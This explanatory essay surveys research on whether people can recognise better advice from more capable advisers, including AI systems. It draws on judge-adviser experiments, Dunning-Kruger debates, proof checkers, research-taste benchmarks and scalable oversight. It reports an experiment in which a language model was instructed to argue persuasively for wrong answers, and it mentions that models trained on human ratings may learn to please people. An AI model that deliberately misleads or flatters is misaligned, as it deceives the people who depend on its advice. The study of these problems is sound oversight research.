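# Whether humans can recognise better advice from systems more capable than themselves

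## What it means to recognise better advice

Advice-taking is decision-making in which one party recommends an answer or action and another decides what to do with it. Psychologists have studied it for decades with human advisers, and researchers in human-computer interaction have since extended the work to machines. Taking advice is harder when the adviser is more capable than the person deciding, because that person often lacks the skill to check the advice.

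*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports an experiment run alongside chess tournaments in Lebanon. A player looks at a position from a past game and judges which side stands better and by how much, choosing among four values measured in pawns. A value of 0.7 is a slight advantage, worth roughly a 60% chance of winning, and 2.4 is a large one, worth roughly 80%. A minus sign means that Black is ahead. For one of the positions, the correct answer, taken from a chess engine, is -0.7. Suppose a player has marked 0.7. She then receives a sheet with the answers of "a player with a rating of 2,335", stronger than anyone taking part, and the adviser's answer is -0.7. She has four minutes to review ten such positions and decide which of her answers to change.

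The player here is the *judge*, who receives advice and makes the final decision. The stronger player is the *adviser*, who can be a person or a machine. The *capability gap* is the difference between how often the adviser and the unaided judge are right on the same kind of question. The 2,335-rated adviser was right on 75% of the positions. Before seeing those answers, players in the lower half of the field by rating were right on 32.9% and players in the upper half on 41.2%, so the gaps were about 42 and 34 percentage points. The gap can also be negative, as it was with the experiment's second adviser, a casual player without a rating who was right only 15% of the time, worse than guessing among four options.

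As of late 2026, people take advice from AI systems on health, education and their personal lives, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) describes. On many questions these systems are right more often than the people who consult them, which can make their advice hard to judge. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, faces the same difficulty wherever humans grade, approve or act on the output of systems that outperform them. Methods for helping a weaker judge in that position are called scalable oversight.

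### Three abilities that come apart

A player might change 0.7 to -0.7 because she looked again after reading the sheet and saw an attack for Black that she had missed. She has then recognised a better answer. If she sees nothing new on the board and switches because the adviser's rating of 2,335 is far above her own, she has recognised a better adviser. This is *deference*, adopting an answer because of who gave it. She may also be able to correct her beliefs about the position or the adviser when she later learns the correct values, a further ability that shows only over time.

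A person can easily have some of these without the others. When a stranger points out that a chess player's queen is under attack, she can see at once that he is right, though she knows nothing else about him. A patient can be sure that a cardiologist knows more than he does and still have no view on which of two drugs is better. A chess player who judges moves well and gives ratings due weight may keep trusting a coach whose evaluations have been wrong all season.

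Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show the separation experimentally in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students answered thirty two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them by text message with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, and after each conversation the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student.

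The students had learned from the model's record. They moved to its answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had been right in none. But they showed no sign of recognising the better answer. The model persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for a wrong one, a difference well within chance. Their accuracy on that last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

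Some of the 61% comes from the design. The fifth question was the one each student felt least sure about, and Jones and colleagues put the rate of switching by chance alone at about 40%. Still, the adviser kept a good deal of influence after four failures in a row. When the researchers withheld the correct answers, even this partial learning disappeared. A consistently wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time, and a consistently right one 38%. Across the four experiments, true claims had an advantage over false ones only when people had started out very confident in their own answer. So people may have some ability to recognise a better answer, but they didn't show it when they were unsure, which is when they would most want advice.

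### Four outcomes

Advice can be correct or wrong, and the judge can accept or reject it. The counts below are invented and cover 100 two-choice questions on which the judge and the adviser initially disagreed.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Advice wrong | 9 | 21 | 30 |

*Under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice, which this judge did in 28 of 70 cases (40%). *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, which the judge did in 9 of 30 cases (30%). The judge accepted 51 recommendations in total, but neither rate can be calculated from that number alone. *Discrimination* is the ability to accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. The judge's discrimination is reflected in the gap between the 60% of correct advice it accepted and the 30% of wrong advice it accepted.

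Because each question has only two answers, a judge who rejects wrong advice keeps a right answer. This judge therefore finishes with 42 + 21 = 63 correct answers. Ignoring the adviser would have given 30, and accepting every recommendation would have given 70. The advice more than doubled the judge's score, but the judge lost seven points by choosing which recommendations to accept.

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. The distinction matters because people's stated trust in a system can be a poor guide to how often they follow its advice.

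*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines the four outcomes only for cases where judge and adviser initially disagree, because if they start with the same answer and the judge keeps it, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found ten that used an older convention, which compares the final answer with the advice regardless of what the judge thought beforehand. Under that convention, a judge who was already wrong, heard the same wrong answer and kept it counts as over-relying. Another ten experiments looked at whether the advice changed the judge's answer or the judge resisted it, so rates of over-reliance from the two groups are not comparable.

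Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which is that counting outcomes can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose the judge in the table could not tell the 70 good recommendations from the 30 bad ones. The best policy would then be to accept all 100, so a judge who accepts 51 relies on the adviser too little. Yet the table shows nine cases of over-reliance, all of which would also occur under the best policy, along with 21 more. Guo and colleagues instead look at cases where the judge and the adviser disagree, and define over- and under-reliance as following the adviser more or less often than an ideally rational judge would with the same information. They separately measure what the judge loses by following the adviser on the wrong occasions.

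This seems to be a good guide to what needs fixing. It also helps us avoid treating each accepted error as a lapse, because a judge who sensibly follows a very good adviser will accept some wrong answers. The simple counts are still the plainest record of what happened, and they don't require assumptions about what an ideal judge would have known.

### The judge-adviser experiment

To fill in such a table, a researcher has to know what the judge thought before seeing the advice. The standard method is the judge-adviser experiment, which goes back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The judge usually gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer, as the chess players and the students above did.

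When the answers are numbers, the experiment yields a finer measure than acceptance or rejection, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, the adviser says 600, and the judge revises the guess to 460. The weight of advice is (460 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 60 / 200 = 0.3. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it fully scores 1, and one who moves away from it gets a negative score. If the adviser gives the same figure as the judge's first guess, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, so here too agreement provides no information.

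If judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best score is a weight of 0.5 on the advice, which averages the two answers. If their accuracy differs but their errors are still independent, and neither errs systematically in one direction, the best weight is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. A judge whose typical error is twice the adviser's has four times the error variance, and so should give the advice a weight of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

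People usually give their own opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which the mean weight given to advice is typically around 0.3. The meta-analysis pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that participants respond to what experimenters tell them about the adviser. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a high-quality one. If those descriptions were accurate, participants adjusted in the right direction but by too little, since an adviser only as good as they were would deserve roughly 48%.

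The same average weight can reflect different behaviour, though. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean of 0.3 could come from a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it whole the other 30%. Earlier work had found weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. In their own experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of two colours on a screen with a machine's help, and compromise was the most common pattern. The measure also records only how far a judge moved, not whether moving was a good idea, so a shift of 0.3 towards a wrong number scores the same as a shift of 0.3 towards the truth.

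### Two models in the judge's head

A judge uses two sets of beliefs to make any decision about advice. The judge's *model of the adviser* consists of beliefs about when and how often the adviser is right. The *model of the subject* consists of the concepts and beliefs the judge uses to understand the subject itself. The chess player's model of the adviser might include the belief that someone rated 2,335 gets most such positions right and is perhaps weaker in endgames. Her model of the subject is her understanding of what makes a position good, such as the safety of a king or the reach of a bishop.

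Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term "reputation formation" for the way judges form a view of their advisers, and made it one of their two central concepts, along with egocentric discounting. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, isolated the effect of such views by giving people identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or humans. When the task was to date a painting or identify where a city photograph was taken, most participants thought an AI would do better than an average person, and they were more likely to revise their answer if the advice was labelled as AI. When the task was to spot sarcasm, 80% thought humans would do better, and the human label had more influence. Among those who revised their answer, the label made little difference to how far they moved, so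 beliefs about the adviser seem to have affected mainly whether people used the advice at all.

A judge's model of an adviser can be accurate about how often the adviser is wrong but not about why. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rated fairly accurately how often the language model had been wrong. When asked why, they rated honest error and deliberate misleading as about equally likely, although the language model was following instructions to mislead. A judge in that position knows how much to discount the adviser based on its record but has little idea what it will do next.

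The remedy also differs between the two models. Guo and colleagues suggest that if people misjudge how often an AI is right, showing them its accuracy on past cases may be enough. That figure would not help the chess player understand bishops. If she knows the adviser's record and still follows the wrong recommendations, she may need better information about each case or a stronger reason to study it.

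Without outside feedback, a judge can test an adviser only against what she already believes about the subject. Where those beliefs are wrong, a correct recommendation will look like an error and lower her opinion of the adviser.

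## Whether judging an answer takes the skill to produce it

If wrong beliefs can make a correct recommendation look like an error, a judge may be unable to recognise better advice once the adviser is far enough ahead. The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Producing a correct answer and recognising one draw on the same knowledge.
2. The judge lacks that knowledge, which is why the adviser is right more often.
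3. Therefore the judge cannot recognise the adviser's better answer.

The conclusion concerns only the answer itself. A judge might still accept it because of the adviser's record.

The psychologist David Dunning (2011) defends a strong form of the shared-knowledge premise in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*. He argues that judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes exactly the same skills as writing a grammatical one, and that the same is true of judging and constructing a sound argument. People without those skills carry what he calls a double burden, because they make mistakes and also cannot tell when they have made one or when somebody else has chosen better.

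*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of how doctors assess themselves, claims only that the knowledge needed to judge an answer is often the same as, or at least similar to, the knowledge needed to produce it. This doesn't imply that people can't recognise better answers than they could produce, because a judge could lack some of the knowledge needed to produce an answer and still have enough to recognise it.

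### What weak performers see in other people's work

The double burden goes back to four studies in Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999). Their best-known finding is that people who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic greatly overestimated their own performance. In the study most relevant to advice, participants took a grammar test and estimated, as percentiles, how their grammatical ability and test score compared with those of their peers. Later they saw how others had answered the same test and rated themselves again. A weak student who recognises better answers should then rate herself lower.

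| Average self-rating (percentile) | Before seeing others' answers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter, grammar ability | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| Top quarter, test score | 69.5 | 79.7 |
| Bottom quarter, grammar ability | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| Bottom quarter, test score | 60.5 | 65.4 |

The strongest students realised that others had done worse than they had assumed, and raised both ratings. Among the weakest, neither change was statistically significant, and their average estimate of their test score rose slightly. Dunning reports the same pattern among medical students who watched videotapes of one another interviewing a parent suspected of child abuse. The best interviewers raised their self-ratings towards their supervisors' assessments, while the worst did not change theirs.

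This is indirect evidence about recognition, because a student can notice that a classmate's answer is better without thinking less of herself. More direct evidence comes from the same grammar study, in which the top quarter of participants judged other people's grammar much more accurately than the bottom quarter did.

Kruger and Dunning also tried supplying the missing knowledge. Participants solved a set of Wason selection tasks, puzzles about which cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. The bottom quarter placed themselves at the 55th percentile on average, but they were actually at the 12th. About half of the participants then had a 20-minute lesson in solving such puzzles and rated their original test again. The weakest of them lowered their estimates by 19 percentile points. This fits the idea that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing one, but it also shows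 that a little of that knowledge can be enough to improve people's judgement.

Weak performers also notice some errors. Dunning describes a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a recording of their work with an instructor. They spotted 92% of the errors the instructor saw in glove use, 24% of those involving cleaning solutions and 15% of those involving swabs. A student like this could probably recognise better advice about gloves but would often miss it about swabs. The premise that the judge "lacks that knowledge" treats knowledge as all-or-nothing, when it varies a good deal within a single task.

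### The flawed evaluator

*On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) extends the argument from judging oneself to judging others. Because most people who assess expertise have flawed expertise themselves, Dunning expects them to overlook exceptional ability and superior ideas. He concludes that organisations often fail to identify the best advice available to them.

On this account, people should find the worst performers easier to identify than the best. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* (Dizdarević, Leskovar and Vukovič, 2024) reports from earlier work that everyone in a group quickly notices the weakest members, but the others mistake the best member's decisions for errors because she knows things they don't. For example, a chess player recognises that leaving a queen undefended is a blunder because she would have avoided it. When a much stronger player gives up a queen for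 an attack that succeeds ten moves later, it can look to her like the same blunder.

If the asymmetry is real, people would be worst at judging the best recommendations of an adviser more capable than themselves. The asymmetry is plausible, but the evidence here is thin. Dizdarević and colleagues repeat the claim in a literature review. Their own studies asked Slovenian school-leavers to rate themselves and their classmates on traits such as teamwork, which did not test the claim.

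### What the statistical objections reach

Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about whether the famous self-ratings reveal any special lack of insight. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that everyone, skilled or not, has the same weak sense of where they stand, and that on an easy test their average guess follows this rule:

guess = 65 + 0.3 × (true percentile − 50)

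Someone at the 12th percentile guesses about 54, which is 42 points too high, while someone at the 88th guesses about 76, which is 12 points too low. The result looks much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though everyone in the example has equal insight.

The factor of 0.3 produces *regression to the mean*. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other. The 65 represents the common tendency to think oneself above average. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn’t*, explains that Krueger and Mueller combined these two effects in a 2002 critique, and that Burson, Larrick and Klayman later developed them into the *noise plus bias* account, in which the bias depends on how hard the task feels. If the 65 is changed to 35, as on a test that everyone finds difficult, the weak performer's estimate is off by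 only 12 points and the strong performer's by 42. Burson and colleagues found such reversals in experiments, where the worst performers on very hard tasks judged their standing more accurately than the best.

Dunning's replies are somewhat convincing. When he and his colleagues corrected for unreliable test scores, weak students still overestimated themselves almost as much. Weak students also overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly, an estimate that doesn't require comparing themselves with anyone else. Offering $100 for an exactly correct estimate didn't make people more accurate.

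In a later exchange, *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites a study that grouped economics students by their earlier grades, so luck on the exam could not affect the grouping. The effect shrank but remained. Dunning also cites Jansen and colleagues, who ran two studies of more than 3,500 people each. In their best statistical model, weak performers were worse at judging their own answers. *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) replies that this difference explains only a small part of the pattern and can't be seen when the results are plotted by quartile. The critics seem to be right that most of the famous gap doesn't need a special explanation.

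But the gap is in how people rate themselves, whereas someone deciding whether to take advice is rating an answer. Regression in self-ratings cannot explain why weak grammarians judged other people's grammar less accurately. It also doesn't easily explain why only the strong students revised their self-ratings after seeing others' work, though that result is less secure because it relies on self-ratings. In *David Dunning* (2024), Dunning complained to Powell that the critics concentrate on the first two of the four original studies, which leaves out the grammar comparison and the logic lesson. McIntosh and Della Sala themselves expect that the poorest performers may often be the least able to tell their successes from their failures.

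Another of their complaints, which does apply to judging others, is that some studies measure nearly the same thing twice. One such study found that people who are bad at telling real news from fake are the most willing to share fake news. The grammar result may have this weakness. Taking a grammar test mostly involves telling right sentences from wrong ones, so people who do badly will also mark their classmates' papers badly, almost by definition. If so, the result supports the shared-knowledge premise for grammar, where producing a right answer and recognising one are nearly the same task, but it is a poor guide to subjects where the two differ.

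### Where checking is cheaper than finding

One of Dunning's own experiments used such a subject. In the word game Boggle, players search a four-by-four grid of letters for hidden words. He and Deanna Caputo found that players didn't account for the words they had missed when they rated their own performance. Yet a player who has overlooked "knife" can confirm it once someone traces it on the grid, because she only needs to know the word and follow the letters, which takes no skill at Boggle.

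A *checkable question* is one whose answer the judge can verify with far less effort or skill than it takes to find. Factoring quadratics seems a better example of a checkable question than of the shared-knowledge claim, which the review of doctors' self-assessment uses it to illustrate. To factor 6x² − 7x − 20, a student has to search for the right combination of numbers. To check the answer (3x + 4)(2x − 5), she multiplies out the brackets and compares the result with the original expression, which she may have learned to do long before she could factor. Yarkoni gives a non-mathematical example. He knows that he is a poor runner because he can't finish runs that other runners find easy, and seeing this takes no running ability.

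A false belief can stop someone from recognising a correct answer even when the answer is easy to check. Dunning gives the example of £100 invested at 5% a year, compounded, for 20 years. The correct answer is £265. People who think that money grows in a straight line answer £200, and they are confident because they are applying a rule. People without such a rule are more aware that they don't know. An adviser who says £265 could therefore find it easier to convince someone with no theory of interest than someone with a wrong one. Anybody can multiply 100 by 1.05 twenty times on a calculator, but they need to understand compounding to know that this is the right calculation.

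### What a proof checker settles

In autumn 2026, AI systems answered a famous mathematical question in a way that many specialists had not expected. The question is how fast the work of multiplying two *matrices*, tables of numbers with n rows and n columns, must grow as n increases. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 operations in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the power to about 2.371. The lowest achievable power, the *exponent* of matrix multiplication, cannot be below 2, because the product alone has n² entries.

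Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be exactly 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions about the exponent to a sense of how the world should be. OpenAI's models proved that it is 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows therefore takes about a billion operations, compared with 100 million if the exponent had been 2 and a trillion with the schoolbook method.

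If the AI had offered the number 9/4 without a proof, specialists could have judged it only by their expectations, and many would have thought it wrong. The proof gave them something to check. On 2 October, OpenAI released an argument that some method achieves 9/4. By 27 October, the complexity theorist Amir Shpilka had explained it in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). Maier lists other researchers who found their own proof or extended the result to further number systems. Nobody had got below 2.37 in decades of trying, yet specialists took only a few weeks to understand how to reach 2.25. This is strong evidence against the claim that people can recognise only what they could have produced, at least for people with years of training in the subject.

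On 24 November, OpenAI released the second part, which shows that no method can do better. It runs to 111 pages and depends on other new manuscripts, so very few people could check it by reading. Readers can instead rely on a *proof checker* such as Lean, a program that tests each step of a proof, written in a formal language, against a small set of logical rules. Go Check Yourself, a site that audits such proofs, rebuilt this one from its source and ran it through two separate checking programs, and both accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

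People still have to check whether the formal statement means what they think it means, since a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Maier read the file containing the statement and found it short and clear. It defines which operations a method may use, counts each as one unit, and defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate that any method can achieve. He noticed that the formal version leaves out division, which the manuscript allows. That makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions does not change it over infinite number systems. But it took someone who knew the field to see the omission and know that it was harmless. Go Check Yourself made a similar check by constructing an example of the objects that one of the proof's lower bounds is about, since a lower bound on objects that do not exist would be true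 but worthless.

A proof checker also doesn't show whether a theorem matters. Maier points out that the 9/4 result won't make computers faster, because it measures arithmetic operations for ever larger matrices rather than running time on actual chips.

Much AI-generated mathematics doesn't yet have the protection of a formal proof. According to the 凤凰网 news report *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026, in Chinese), OpenAI's collection held 730 manuscripts in late November, and about 42% of the main results had formal proofs. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts that had no formal proof, after someone found a sign error. Readers of such work have to follow the argument themselves, and even people who would recognise a wrong sign at once if someone pointed to it can easily miss it in a long argument.

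### Advice that must be tried first

Some advice, such as which experiment a researcher should run next, is hard to check until the judge has acted on it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, but a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so the model's own coding ability doesn't affect its score. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 AI chip or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

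Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much computing each participant needs to reach a given result. A model that matches an expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice the experimental taste. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

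A researcher who receives an experimental plan from such a model has no quick check like multiplying out the brackets. She can run the model's plan and her own and compare the scores, which takes no special skill but uses up the computing time that good advice was supposed to save. Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask their experts to pick out the better plans in advance, so the results show a capability gap on this kind of question but not how well people would recognise the better plan.

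Judging whole research proposals is harder still, because a proposal may never receive a clear score. For *TASTE*, a different benchmark with a similar name, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to rate proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the judgements that raters had made with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Even on these pairs, they estimate that human researchers agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

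Baig and colleagues take this to mean that the model judges proposals less well than people do, and they may be right. But they used human preferences as the correct answers, for lack of anything better. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also disagree with them, and each disagreement would lower its score.

### The dispute over outsourcing alignment research

The same difficulty underlies a dispute about whether people could hand alignment research over to AI systems. John Wentworth (2023) thinks they mostly could not. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it can be done in principle.

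Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that people who outsource work they don't understand may ask for the wrong thing or misunderstand what they receive. They also can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud. The same problem applies to AI, because developers often train models by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and raters who can't recognise expert thinking can't reliably reward it. Worst of all, people may not notice when the work has failed, and then they can't use the usual remedy of seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.

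None of this requires a dishonest adviser. In one of his examples, someone asks GPT-3, an early language model, whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has proposed. The model responds with text that would be likely to follow the question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's workings and confirms that it is only predicting text, so their boss decides that the answer must be trustworthy because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. The model hasn't deceived anyone, but its answer has no connection with whether the plan is good.

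A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay accepts many of these points but thinks he neglects the main reason for hope, that validation is easier than generation. People can understand ideas they could never have come up with. If they couldn't, the reviewer argues, open debate would be useless, and someone who had solved alignment would be no more convincing than someone with a wrong solution. But the reviewer warns that even if an AI learns to explain its answers well in training, nobody can be sure the skill will carry over to alignment research without testing it there. A reckless laboratory might also follow reckless advice. Relying on AI advice would require small steps, long reflection on each proposal and safeguards against deception that do not yet exist. The reviewer also mentions that a form of debate between AI systems might help.

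How well open debate works is disputed. Dunning lists the marketplace of ideas among the things that suffer when evaluators are flawed. The example of the specialists who took up the 9/4 result supports the reviewer, but they had a proof to work through and were already close to the subject. People can also understand an explanation without knowing whether it is true. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students were about as easily persuaded of wrong answers as of right ones.

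Much of the disagreement seems to depend on which part of alignment research one has in mind. The reviewer's principle holds for the research that ends in a proof or a measurable result. Wentworth's case is strongest where nobody has yet worked out what to ask. A proof checker could settle the client's request by confirming that no more than two lines in a plane can all be perpendicular to one another, but it couldn't work out what he should have asked for.

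Wentworth expects that a client who knows somewhat more will usually do somewhat better, even without becoming an expert. He therefore advises people who hope to outsource alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves first.

### How far recognition outruns production

The gap in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one depends on the question and on what the adviser supplies with the answer. A weaker chess player will find it hard to judge a bare evaluation of -0.7, but she can follow a short sequence of moves that wins White's queen. The order below, from the widest gap to the narrowest, is a judgement based on the cases above, not a measurement.

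1. *Claims with a machine-checked proof.* The judge needs to understand the statement and its definitions, and can leave the proof to the checker. The main danger is a statement that means something other than it seems to.
2. *Answers with a short test.* Examples are a factored quadratic or a word in a puzzle. Elementary skill is enough, provided that the judge knows which test to apply.
3. *Answers with an explanation that trained people can follow.* The margin can be very wide for specialists and close to zero for everyone else, who must rely on the specialists.
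4. *Advice with a measurable result.* Anyone can read the score of an experiment once it has run. How much this helps depends on what a trial costs and whether the judge can undo a bad choice.
5. *Answers that call for the same skill to judge as to produce.* Grammar is the clearest case. A short lesson may be enough to make a judge competent, but she then becomes a better producer too.
6. *Questions without a timely result or a settled aim.* Proposals for making future AI systems safe are often of this kind. The judge can compare them with expert opinion, which a better answer may contradict.

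## Choosing whom to trust when the answer cannot be judged

A judge who cannot assess an answer can still try to assess the adviser. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gave this difficulty its modern form, the *novice/expert problem*. Two apparent experts contradict each other, and a novice has no opinion of her own that she is willing to rely on. The problem is whether she can have good reason to trust one of them more while remaining a novice.

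The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that such trust is blind, because the novice lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that she can have reasons of another kind, for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. He lists five places to look for them:

1. the arguments that the experts offer for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by other experts, including formal credentials
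4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

### Goldman's evidence and AI advisers

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice cannot find out whether it is true. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so she can rarely follow the argument to its conclusion. But she can still watch two experts debate, and if one answers every point while the other leaves points unanswered, Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, because a well-coached speaker can give them too.

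A language model can reply smoothly to almost any objection within seconds, whether its claim is right or wrong, so fluency is very weak evidence, as the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest. It is also unclear how much weight people give to arguments. In an experiment with 1,269 people, *Justification optional* found that participants accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a person. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people relied more on whether health advice seemed intuitive than on who gave it. Relying on intuition does the most harm when advice is correct but unexpected, which is when a capable adviser is most useful.

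Someone who doubts one model's answer may ask a second model. Suppose that advisers X and Y both believe a claim H. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds to the evidence from X only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

In other words, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A guru's followers fail this test if they repeat everything he says, or if they repeat only some of it but are as likely to repeat his errors as his correct claims. The invented figures below are for a two-choice question on which the judge has no view and the first model is right 80% of the time.

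| Second model | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equally good | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Shares many errors | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Agrees regardless of the truth | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Models trained on similar data may well share errors, though how many depends on the models and the subject. Ten identical answers from one model mostly show that the model is consistent. A judge can estimate how much two models' errors overlap by giving both models questions whose answers she knows and counting how often the second repeats the first one's mistakes. Goldman also allows that an expert who starts from a colleague's view can add evidence by looking for objections the colleague never considered and finding that they fail. A judge could therefore ask the second model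 to look for objections to the first one's answer, which may tell her more than asking it the same question.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle that one person's agreement with another adds no evidence when it depends on the other's view, and argues that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that people may choose well whom to follow. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one because the larger one did best in tests, the imitation is evidence of the larger model's quality. But a judge who has already seen those test results learns nothing more from the small model's agreement on a particular question.

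For AI systems, benchmark scores and outside evaluations take the place of credentials. They are only as reliable as the evaluators' answer key, which can be a problem when the system is more capable than the people who wrote the key. This could be the case for the benchmark of research proposals described earlier.

Goldman illustrates the influence of experts' interests with a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. Their developers do face such pressure, however, and a model trained on human ratings may learn to give answers that please people. If every developer trains models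 this way, a second opinion from another model won't reveal the problem. Goldman makes the same point about biases that affect a whole profession.

Alvin Goldman thinks that an adviser's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes check an answer later, even if she could not judge it when it was given. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who cannot diagnose a fault can tell whether the car starts after the repair. When an adviser is repeatedly right on questions with many possible answers, luck becomes a poor explanation.

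AI advisers are easier to test than people, because a tester can quickly ask a model thousands of questions with known answers. But the results are a good guide only to how the same model will answer similar questions, and developers often replace their models.

### Cognitive islands

In some subjects, outsiders can't read the track record. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a subject a *cognitive island* if it meets two conditions:

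- Non-experts have no test with which to recognise expertise in it.
- It has no link to another subject where they do have such a test.

Particle physics meets only the first condition. Most people cannot judge a paper in the field, but nuclear engineers rely on its results, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen also gives number theory as a plausible example of a subject with no test for outsiders, since he cannot tell a good proof from gibberish, although outsiders can now test formal proofs with a proof checker. He thinks morality and art are the likeliest islands. An immoral person, for example, would not recognise a good moral adviser's advice as good.

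Michael Cholbi argued that people who need a moral expert's advice can't identify an expert, while people who can identify one are experts themselves and don't need the advice. His argument would apply to any cognitive island, Nguyen's term for a field where it takes expertise to recognise an expert. Nguyen accepts the conclusion for complete novices, but argues that expertise comes in degrees and that even experts need one another. In one of his cases, a teacher must decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism. He follows the advice of a friend who quickly reaches the moral conclusions that he would reach after a month's thought. In another, a man who often misses racial insensitivity relies on a friend whose judgement he has found sound on other moral questions.

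People who can rely only on their own judgment can still discover that someone else's is better. Nguyen describes an academic adviser who keeps challenging a person's views with new arguments, which that person usually comes to see as better than their own. This is good evidence that the adviser's judgment is better only if the person is more likely to be persuaded by sound arguments than by unsound ones. A persuasive AI system could produce the same experience without being right.

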